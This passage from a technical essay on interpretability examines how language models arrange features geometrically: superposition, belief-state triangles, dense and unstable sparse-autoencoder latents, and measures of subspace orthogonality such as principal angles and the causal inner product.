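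Nanda remained unsure why the vectors should form separate groups. Jermyn suggested that exact orthogonality requires separate subspaces, and Nanda answered with eight vectors spaced evenly around a plane, where many pairs are orthogonal but the vectors don't divide into orthogonal subspaces. Jermyn then counted orthogonal pairs. For Nanda's 1,000 vectors, two groups give about 250,000, while ten overlapping sets of 100 mutually orthogonal vectors give about 50,000. Nanda suspected that placing all the vectors along d orthogonal lines gives the most orthogonal pairs, which follows from Turán's theorem about graphs. But a decoder cannot distinguish features that point the same way. Groups of two or three dimensions may be a compromise between having many orthogonal pairs and keeping features distinguishable, though neither Jermyn nor Nanda settled this.

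### Correlated features

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that were always active together tended to get orthogonal directions in separate groups. When there was no room for this, they moved close together, and with even less room they merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to share a subspace and point in opposite directions, since they could not interfere in practice.

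In a larger toy model with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If language models do the same, an analyst who samples text from a single domain could find orthogonal features and no sign of superposition. The analyst would find the shared dimensions only by comparing those features with features from other domains.

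Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations from real text. They joined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text into one sample and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in it. They trained the same type of ReLU model on about 1.6 million samples. The words are the features, so the true features are known, but their correlations are those of natural text.

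Interference could help as well as harm. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their directions partly align, so one word helps the model reconstruct the other. The effect was strong for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The model explained more than half the variance of each of these words in real samples but almost none when it had to reconstruct the word alone. In 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar contexts without the word.

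Correlations can also create ordered shapes. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle that matched their pattern of co-occurrence in the text. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of them were orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because it needs no ReLU. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition at an R² threshold of 0.5, and 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

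In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU model's arrangement of the features depended on the number of dimensions. It placed them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, used opposite pairs with six to ten, and made them all orthogonal with twelve. A penalty on large weights also favours the correlated arrangement, which needs shorter direction vectors overall. These results are consistent with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose features had no small set of dominant principal components for a model to exploit. Together, they show that related features can be orthogonal or closely aligned, depending on the data and the space available.

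Ordered shapes can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is present, from value-coding features, which give a quantity such as a coordinate. They trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network learned a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22.4% when they removed only those directions. A factor's belief state is value-coding in this sense, since its position in the plane gives a set of probabilities. The proposed test is whether co-occurrence in the data explains the shape. If it does, the shape may be a product of superposition.

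### Composition and superposition

Olah describes a more general conflict between superposition and composition, where composition means that features combine freely, as when any colour can go with any shape. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. They can represent only ten on/off features that combine freely, because ten such features already have 1,024 combinations. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 items, but reading them requires a nonlinear decoder.

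A factored representation relies on composition, because its factors can be in any combination of states. If every combination occurs, no patterns are left to represent other features. Olah notes that composition and superposition can mix when only a few features combine at a time, because the patterns for combinations that never occur can represent other features. In an example taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, colours are in superposition with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can combine with any shape.

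### Capacity in 4,096 dimensions

A space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions or 2,048 planes can be mutually orthogonal. If the cosine between any two directions can be as large as 0.1, a standard bound for random vectors guarantees that at least 28,000 directions fit. If it can be as large as 0.2, the bound guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷.

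Planes can overlap slightly in the same way. Pairing up the 28,000 directions gives 14,000 planes, almost seven times as many as could be mutually orthogonal. No vector in one plane has a cosine above about 0.22 with any vector in another. But a linear decoder could not read all 14,000 at once, so the extra planes are useful only if most of them are empty at any one time.

### Dense subspaces that share dimensions

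This suggests a hybrid structure in which each factor has a dense code in its own small subspace, but the subspaces of different factors overlap. It combines the dense codes of a factored representation with the shared dimensions of superposition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state a version of this as the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is a sum of sparse, low-dimensional features, far more of them than there are dimensions:

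h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is a low-dimensional vector that gives the state of feature i and is zero when the feature is absent. The matrix Vᵢ maps it into a subspace of the activation space. The subspaces are δ-orthogonal, meaning the dot product between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in another never exceeds a small number δ. Engels and colleagues also require each feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Without this condition, any two one-dimensional features could count as a single two-dimensional feature. A factor whose hidden state is always certain would not meet the condition, because its activations would occur only at the corners of the triangle.

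Whether the hybrid saves space depends on each factor's presence probability, the share of contexts in which that factor matters for prediction. Suppose 10,000 factors have randomly placed planes in 4,096 dimensions, and each adds a vector of length one when it is present. A random plane captures 2/4,096 of a vector's squared length on average. With a presence probability of 0.2%, about 20 factors are present at a time. Their combined interference in one factor's plane has about 1% of the squared length of that factor's own vector, so it is about a tenth as long. If all 10,000 were present, the interference would have almost five times the squared length of that vector.

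Dense codes make interference harder to filter than in the toy model. A ReLU with a negative bias can discard weak readings when a feature is usually either off or clearly on. In a dense code, a small change in position may reflect a real change in the factor's probabilities, and the same filter would erase it. The code must also distinguish an absent factor from one that is present but uncertain. If a factor's triangle is centred at the origin, both cases give the zero vector. A model could avoid this by placing the triangle away from the origin, but the vector would be longer and interfere more with other factors.

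In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, all five factors contribute to every token, so each has a presence probability of 1. Sharing dimensions would bring no advantage, especially as the five factors need only 10 of the 120 dimensions in the main model. Both a general preference for orthogonality and the hybrid would therefore predict orthogonal subspaces. Their predictions differ when there are many factors and each is rarely present. If whole subspaces behave like the correlated features in the toy model, a hybrid would keep factors that often occur together nearly orthogonal, while factors that rarely occur together would share dimensions.

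## Dense codes inside a subspace

Whether or not the factor subspaces overlap, the code inside each of them can be dense.

### Three meanings of "dense"

Interpretability researchers use the word for three different properties:

- A latent is dense if it fires on many tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set the threshold at 10% of tokens.
- A code is dense inside a subspace if most coordinates are non-zero on most relevant inputs, whichever axes the analyst chooses.
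- A code for a set of items is maximally dense if every pattern of its neurons represents a different item, like Olah's sixteen coloured shapes on four neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that such extreme superposition makes most sense when items never occur together.

The claim about factor subspaces concerns density inside a subspace, which doesn't require latents to fire often. A factor that matters in 0.2% of contexts can have a dense code in its plane, even though its latents will be inactive on almost all tokens. Conversely, a latent for a yes/no property such as "this token is a noun" may fire on a fifth of all tokens and need only one direction.

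### Positions and angles in a belief triangle

Suppose a factor has three hidden states, and the corners of its belief triangle are at (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). The origin is then the centre, where all three states are equally likely. A belief's position is the average of the corners, weighted by the probabilities. The belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is at

0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (−0.87, −0.5) + 0.2 × (0.87, −0.5) = (−0.09, 0.25).

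The direction from the centre shows which states the context favours, and the distance shows how strongly. With the Mess3 settings used earlier, the belief after one A is at (0, 0.4) and the belief after two As is at (0, 0.6). The vector for the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 19 degrees from both. This belief gives next-token probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, close to the 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30 that follow a single A. The vector for a single C is 120 degrees from the vector for a single A, and the most likely token after a single C is another C.

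If every context had a vector orthogonal to all others, the network would need one dimension per context. A linear readout fitted to some contexts would also give no information about the rest. Shai and colleagues therefore treat small angles inside a factor's subspace as meaningful. The theory does not predict the 19 degrees exactly, because a network may stretch the triangle, but a plane can hold at most two mutually orthogonal directions regardless of stretching.

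A belief has a zero coordinate only if it lies on one of the axes. Rotating the axes by 19 degrees gives the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the coordinates (0, 0.26), but the belief after A is then no longer on an axis. The three beliefs that can follow a single token are 120 degrees apart, so two perpendicular axes through the centre can pass through only one of them. The beliefs after longer contexts spread over the triangle, and two axes miss most of them wherever the analyst puts the origin.

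Using the three probabilities themselves as coordinates still gives a dense code, because all three are always non-zero. With these settings, even an endless run of A's raises the probability of the matching state only to 9/11, and no context lowers any state's probability below 1/11. If each token revealed the state, the belief would always put probability 1 on a single state, and three latents, one active at a time, would describe it completely.

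### A test for features that do not split

Engels and colleagues measure how nearly a feature meets each of their two conditions for being reducible. The separability index tests for independent parts, such as latitude and longitude might be. It is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the parts of the feature f after a rotation, I is their mutual information, and the minimum is over all rotations. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent.

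The mixture index tests for parts that do not occur together, such as breeds of dog with a direction each. It is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and constants c. In a plane, this is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A high value means that one coordinate is nearly zero on most inputs.

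Three equally likely points at the corners of a triangle show why both indices are necessary. Their separability index is 0.92 bits, because each coordinate gives information about the other under every rotation. But a line through two corners contains two of the three points, so their mixture index is 0.67.

To find candidates in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and measured both indices on planes spanned by principal components. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle in order, with a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48. The groups for days, months and years scored among the most irreducible. The days are barely less separable than the corners of the triangle, so the case for a true two-dimensional feature depends mostly on the lower mixture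 index. Because the indices vary by degree, researchers can use them to rank candidates but not to prove that a feature is irreducible.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that such circles are a problem for superposition as a complete theory. If superposition explained everything that matters, someone who knew what every feature means and when it is active could rebuild the activation space with any set of nearly orthogonal directions, and the copy would be as useful to the model as the original. But the copy would lose the order of the days. A reader's comment on the post adds that superposition attributes non-zero cosines between features to a lack of room, so the cosines should be meaningless, but they clearly have meaning.

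This argument is weaker for the months than for a belief triangle. In the post, a superposition description can include correlations between features, and Prieto and colleagues obtained an ordered circle of months from word co-occurrence alone. In a belief triangle, position gives the probabilities of the hidden states, so a list of the features present would leave out most of the information.

### How a sparse dictionary covers a plane

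SAE activations are usually non-negative, so one latent covers a half-line and two cover only the wedge between them. Three latents that point from the center of the belief triangle to its corners cover the whole plane. Every belief lies between two corner directions, so at most two latents need to be active. For example, measured from the center, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.3 times the first corner direction plus 0.1 times the second. Four latents in two opposite pairs also cover the plane with at most two active.

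An SAE can instead use many latents, each for a narrow range of directions, and activate only the nearest. Engels and colleagues expect SAEs to do this because the sparsity penalty discourages activating a second latent. If beliefs are spread evenly around the centre, seven evenly spaced latents with one active miss about 6% of the squared length on average, and twenty miss about 0.8%. The SAE activates one fewer latent per token but needs a larger dictionary.

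Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this choice for manifolds, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes in the activations. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. It tiles the manifold if different latents cover different regions. Tiling is called shattering when the regions share almost no active latents, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap.

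They first trained SAEs on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and flat discs, in 128 dimensions. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution. So the same geometry can look quite different depending on the SAE's settings.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one by one and measured how well the group reconstructed the shape. Reconstruction stopped improving only when the number of latents far exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. No single latent showed that the years form one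 continuous curve.

To recover the curve, an analyst must work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues cluster latents on the assumption that those for one feature have similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group the latents for colours, days and temperature, while statistics about which latents fire together succeeded. Latents that jointly span a subspace can be nearly orthogonal, and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. An analyst who relies only on cosine similarity could therefore miss dense subspaces.

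### Latents that fire on many tokens

If a factor matters in almost every context and a few latents cover its subspace, those latents should fire often. SAEs do contain such dense latents, and some researchers have tried to remove them as training artefacts. To test whether they are artefacts, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, which suggests that dense latents come from the model's activations rather than from SAE training.

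Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine between the two latents' encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder weights, and the product usually exceeds 0.9. Such a pair describes one coordinate, with one latent for positive values and the other for negative ones. Two pairs could cover the plane of a belief triangle, but they could equally represent two unrelated quantities. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the coordinates together, for instance with the separability index.

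Sun and colleagues identified several functions for dense latents. Some track the position in a sentence, paragraph or context. Twenty-one of the dense latents in layer 25, or 20%, promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. Another 40% lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next, and some of these control how spread out the prediction is.

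A group in the middle layers has no fixed meaning. One pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the output resembled. For the eleven pairs where steering worked best, 2% to 5% of the judgments were unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% were unclear when they came from other texts. The model may be reusing one direction for whatever distinction matters in the current text, which would be hard to describe with a dictionary that gives each direction one meaning.

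Shai and colleagues suggest that belief geometry may help explain dense latents. The evidence is compatible with this explanation but does not favor it over others. Position and the spread of a prediction are continuous, but each needs only one dimension. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions, since other combinations of latents that fire together could reconstruct that subspace equally well.

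### Latents that change with the random seed

Bhalla and colleagues propose the same ambiguity as one reason why SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values learn different dictionaries. If beliefs are spread evenly around the centre of a plane, rotating a ring of latents leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the data don't determine the latents' exact directions.

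Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often SAE latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. The runs differed only in their starting values. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Of all latents, 52.2% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 9.8% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

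The unstable latents of different runs spanned similar spaces, even though individual latents rarely reappeared. Directions computed from one run's unstable latents explained those of other runs well. The effective rank of the unstable latents, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59% to 65% of the model's dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable latents. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is still about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two in the plane of one factor. Part of the difference between unstable and stable latents may come from set size, since each run has about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones. A smaller set of random vectors also has a lower effective rank.

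Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a synthetic test that a small shared subspace is enough to make SAE latents unstable across runs. They generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to one plane. Across runs, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

However, the threshold of 0.7 can miss the simplest form of the ambiguity, a rotation of evenly spaced latents within a plane. With four such latents, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. Any rotation would therefore count as a match, and the latents would appear stable. If the synthetic test used the same threshold, its unstable latents probably pointed partly out of the plane or covered it unevenly. A factor with a dense code in a plane could thus produce stable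 latents, and unstable latents are weak evidence for such factors.

Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so they are also not the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. Unstable latents mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them does little damage to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues remove four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

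The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on large entries had only 0.3% unstable latents at a similar number of active entries, but they explained 83% of the variance rather than 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that ambiguity within a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but they don't claim that it produces all of them.

### The assumption behind sparse autoencoders

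Shai and colleagues go further and write that dense belief geometry "invalidates" an explicit assumption behind SAEs. They say this assumption comes from the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and holds that all concepts would be orthogonal if a model had enough dimensions.

The 2022 paper provides some basis for this reading. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network noisily simulates a much larger, sparse network that has the same features without interference. They had in mind a definition of a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large model, and separate neurons are orthogonal. But they say they are not overly attached to this definition, and they refer readers to an appendix on multidimensional features. They define superposition as having more features than dimensions. The more recent definition by Shi and colleagues requires overlapping directions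 and a decoder that can read each feature. It doesn't depend on what a larger model would do.

The belief geometry also does not directly contradict the assumption, which is about features. The vectors that Shai and colleagues find at small angles belong to contexts, and contexts that share features have non-orthogonal activations even if all the features are orthogonal.

Even the three hidden states could have orthogonal directions. If each state has its own axis and the activation is the sum of these axes weighted by the states' probabilities, the activations form a flat triangle in three dimensions. Subtracting the average activation, as PCA does, leaves a triangle in a plane with its corners 120 degrees apart around the origin. The Bloch Walk's vectors fill a disc, which has no finite set of corners to serve as states, but two signed coordinates at right angles describe it exactly.

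The evidence counts more strongly against the assumption that few features are active at once. The five-factor transformer uses all five planes on every token, so an exact SAE needs about ten active latents, which is no simpler than using ten ordinary axes. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 factors is present with probability 0.2%, so about 20 are present at a time. They need about 40 active latents, fewer than the 64 that Gerasimov and colleagues allowed. An SAE can therefore describe the hybrid sparsely even though each factor has a dense code.

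Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs on similar grounds. An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and its latents can describe a continuous subspace one region at a time. But steering with a single latent can push the activation off the manifold, and a label for a single latent describes only one region of the concept.

A successful sparse description also does not show that its latents are the model's own units. The Apollo Research post gives the example of a space where distance represents difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other blue things and near those about other boats. A clustering method would find both groups, even though the space is organised by distance. SAEs may succeed for a similar reason. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored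 nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

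## What orthogonality means and how it is measured

The cosine of the angle between two lines through the origin shows how close they are to orthogonal. Comparing larger subspaces takes several angles, because they can lie close together in one direction and at right angles in another. These angles are rarely exactly 90 degrees in a trained network, so an analyst also needs to know how small an overlap must be to count as evidence of orthogonality.

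### Principal angles and overlap

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to those that gave the earlier angles. There are as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

A matrix calculation gives all the angles at once. It starts from an orthonormal basis for each subspace, which is a set of directions of length one at right angles to each other. If M is the matrix of dot products between the two bases, its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. Shai and colleagues average their squares:

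overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ) / m,

where m is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The result is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if the smaller one lies inside the larger. The sum of squared cosines equals the sum of the squared entries of M, so the overlap does not depend on which orthonormal bases the analyst picks.

For example, let A be the plane of the first two axes in a four-dimensional space, and let B be the plane with the basis (½, ½, √½, 0) and (½, −½, 0, √½). The entries of M are ½, ½, ½ and −½. Their squares add up to 1, so the overlap is ½, and both principal angles are 45 degrees. Yet each basis vector of B is at least 60 degrees from each basis vector of A, so comparing basis vectors pair by pair would make the planes look further apart than they are.

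The floor and a wall of a room also have an overlap of ½. They share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. They are perpendicular in the everyday sense, but they are not orthogonal subspaces. One direction in the floor lies entirely inside the wall and another has no component in it, whereas in the four-dimensional example every direction in A has half its squared length in B. This difference matters to someone editing a model, but the average is the same in both cases, so it is worth looking at the individual angles too.

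### Overlap by chance

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d, which is the average share of a vector's squared length that such a subspace captures. For planes (k = 2), the average overlap is 0.017 in the 120 dimensions of Shai and colleagues' main model, 0.0026 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.0005 in 4,096 dimensions. An overlap of 0.017 corresponds to a typical angle of about 83 degrees, and an overlap of 0.0005 to about 89 degrees.

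Near-orthogonality in a large model is therefore weak evidence on its own, since two unrelated planes would be nearly orthogonal too. In 4,096 dimensions, even an overlap of 0.01 suggests that the planes are related, because it is about twenty times the chance level.

The value of d should reflect the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, which can be smaller than the width of the network. If they vary in only ten dimensions, and equally in each, random planes in that space overlap by 0.2 on average. A measured overlap of 0.05 would be three times the chance level for 120 dimensions (0.017) but a quarter of the chance level for ten. The five-factor code needs ten dimensions, so a low overlap between its planes is much stronger evidence of orthogonality than a comparison with 0.017 would suggest.

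Shai and colleagues use randomly initialised models as their baseline, and the factor subspaces of these models overlap substantially. The comparison shows that training reduces the overlap. But training also changes how many dimensions the activations use, so it would be useful to add a second baseline of random planes drawn from the space that the trained model's activations occupy.

### Adding up dimensions

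The other test that Shai and colleagues use compares dimensions. For two subspaces,

dim(A + B) = dim(A) + dim(B) − dim(A ∩ B),

where A + B contains all sums of a vector from A and a vector from B, and A ∩ B contains the vectors they share. They estimate each factor's dimension from data in which only that factor varies, and then the dimension of all these datasets together, which they call the union. If the dimensions of the factors add up to the dimension of the union, the subspaces have no direction in common, which, as noted earlier, is weaker than orthogonality.

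Using effective dimensions does not fix this. Suppose two factors each move the activations along a line, with equal variance, and the lines are 30 degrees apart. The principal components of the combined data explain (1 + cos 30°)/2 = 93.3% and (1 − cos 30°)/2 = 6.7% of the variance. At the 95% threshold, the union has two effective dimensions and each factor has one, so the lines pass the test as perfectly additive even though their overlap is 0.75.

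At this threshold, two such lines pass if they are more than about 26 degrees apart. Shai and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for thresholds from 90% to 99%. To pass, the two lines must be more than 37 degrees apart at 90% but only more than 11 degrees apart at 99%, so a higher threshold makes the test less strict by allowing more overlap.

Even when factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, the effective dimension of their union can be smaller than the sum of their effective dimensions. For example, if one factor accounts for 96% of the combined variance and an orthogonal factor for the other 4%, the union has an effective dimension of 1, while the factors' dimensions add up to 2. So the gap between the sum and the union is only a rough guide to how many directions the factors share.

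The test is more useful when there are many subspaces, because pairwise overlaps can miss crowding. In the earlier example of 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, no two directions had a cosine above 0.1, so every pairwise overlap was at most 0.01 and each pair looked close to orthogonal. But the dimensions add up to 28,000, and the union can have at most 4,096, which shows that the directions are in superposition.

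### Writing and reading directions

A factor has two kinds of direction in activation space. The activation moves along a writing direction when the factor changes. A probe or a later layer recovers the factor's value by taking the dot product of the activation with a reading direction.

For an exact readout of a one-dimensional factor, the reading direction must have a dot product of 1 with that factor's writing direction and 0 with all the others. If the writing directions are orthogonal, each can also serve as its own reading direction. Otherwise the two sets differ, and so may the angles within them. Suppose three factors have these directions, whose lengths do not matter for the angles:

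| Factor | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The writing directions of factors 1 and 2 are 90 degrees apart, but their reading directions are 60 degrees apart because both must cancel the contribution of factor 3. The overlap between factors 1 and 2 is therefore 0 when measured with writing directions and 0.25 when measured with reading directions.

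Shai and colleagues have a method for finding each kind of direction. To find writing directions, they vary one factor while holding the others fixed. This is difficult when factors depend on each other, so they propose using the weights of a linear regression instead, which are reading directions. The two methods should agree if the code is factored and orthogonal, but an overlap measured with one is not directly comparable with an overlap measured with the other.

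Fitted probes can also pick up correlations in the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on such text could partly rely on gender, and its direction would then reflect the sample as well as the model.

Reading and writing directions also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose two writing directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and two probes read along the same directions. If the second coordinate of every activation is doubled, the writing directions become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are 127 degrees apart. To give the same readings as before, each probe must halve its second weight, which puts the reading directions 53 degrees apart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation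 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule for converting reading directions into writing directions is consistent under all such changes unless the analyst also chooses an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. They point out that researchers often compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity, as if both were the same kind of object.

For someone editing a model, orthogonal writing directions are enough only if later layers read along those same directions.

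### Why a network might prefer right angles

Noise gives a network one reason to write factors in orthogonal directions. Suppose a later layer must read a factor written along the unit vector u and ignore another written along the unit vector v, at an angle t to u. The reading vector r must be perpendicular to v, and the component of u perpendicular to v has length sin t. For r to have a dot product of 1 with u, its length must therefore be at least 1/sin t. As t shrinks from 90° towards 0°, this minimum length grows, and a longer r amplifies noise more.

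If the activation also contains noise of equal size in every direction, the noise in the reading is proportional to the length of r. Compared with its size at 90 degrees, the noise in the reading is 1.15 times as large at 60 degrees, 2 times as large at 30 degrees and 5.8 times as large at 10 degrees. A transformer's activations are normally deterministic, but anything in them unrelated to the two factors, such as interference from other features, affects the reading in much the same way.

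This argument is better at explaining why a network would avoid small angles than why it would reach exact orthogonality. At 83 degrees, the typical angle between random planes in 120 dimensions, the noise is less than 1% higher than at 90 degrees, so there is little to gain from further training. A penalty on large weights would add some pressure toward orthogonality because it favours short reading vectors, but Shai and colleagues trained their models without weight decay.

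The argument also assumes that some later layer uses one factor without the other. If the network always uses the two together, separating them has less benefit. For features that often occur together, a penalty on large weights can even favour aligned directions, as Prieto and colleagues found in their toy models. The pressure towards orthogonality should be strongest for factors that vary independently and that later layers read separately.

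### Which inner product?

All the angles so far were computed with the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues question whether it is the right choice, starting from the last step of a language model. In that step, the context x has a vector λ(x), each token y has a vector γ(y), called its unembedding, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves all these dot products unchanged, so the predictions and the training loss stay the same. But it can change the angles between token vectors almost arbitrarily, so training on the loss alone does not determine those angles.

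An analyst can't choose whichever inner product gives the neatest result, because for any set of linearly independent subspaces, some inner product makes them all orthogonal. The colour and shape directions at 60 degrees, for example, become orthogonal if the analyst uses the values of colour and shape as coordinates and takes the ordinary dot product. Orthogonality under an inner product chosen to fit the subspaces therefore shows only that they are linearly independent, meaning that the dimension of their sum equals the sum of their dimensions.

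Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map preserves exact rank and the dimension of an intersection. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, principal angles and dimension counts based on a share of the variance. The additivity test, as Shai and colleagues run it, therefore also depends on the inner product.

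Whether an angle is meaningful also depends on where it is measured. An attention head compares query vectors with key vectors through their dot products. A change of coordinates in the query and key weights can alter the angles between keys while preserving these dot products, so those angles are not a property of the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues note that this change does not affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

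Most current transformers, including those of Shai and colleagues, also use the ordinary dot product in their own computations, because each layer normalises the activation before reading it, dividing it by a measure of its Euclidean length. Stretching the residual stream along one direction would change this length by a different amount for each context, and adjusting the weights could not in general undo that. This is a reason to measure angles with the dot product, but it does not imply that a network will place its factors at right angles.

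### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not causally separable. They define a causal inner product as one that makes any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

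To find one without listing every concept, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of candidates, from which they choose

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. They state that they have no principle for singling out this member of the family. It is equivalent to whitening the token vectors, that is, rescaling the space until they have equal variance in every direction, and then using the ordinary dot product.

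The causal inner product also relates the direction used to measure a concept to the direction used to change it. Averaging the differences between token vectors for pairs such as "queen" and "king" gives a direction for measuring gender in a context vector. Multiplying that direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives one that, when added to the context vector, should change gender without affecting separable concepts.

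Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, capitalisation and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms. Adding the gender direction to a context's vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king". They studied only the final vectors and left the intermediate layers to later research.

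Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish formed simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in other dimensions). In hierarchies, the vector for a narrower concept such as "mammal" was roughly the vector for the broader concept "animal" plus a part orthogonal to it.

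### The objection from random concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these patterns would appear for almost any concepts. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. The patterns also appeared for real animal categories when they replaced the trained model's token vectors with random ones.

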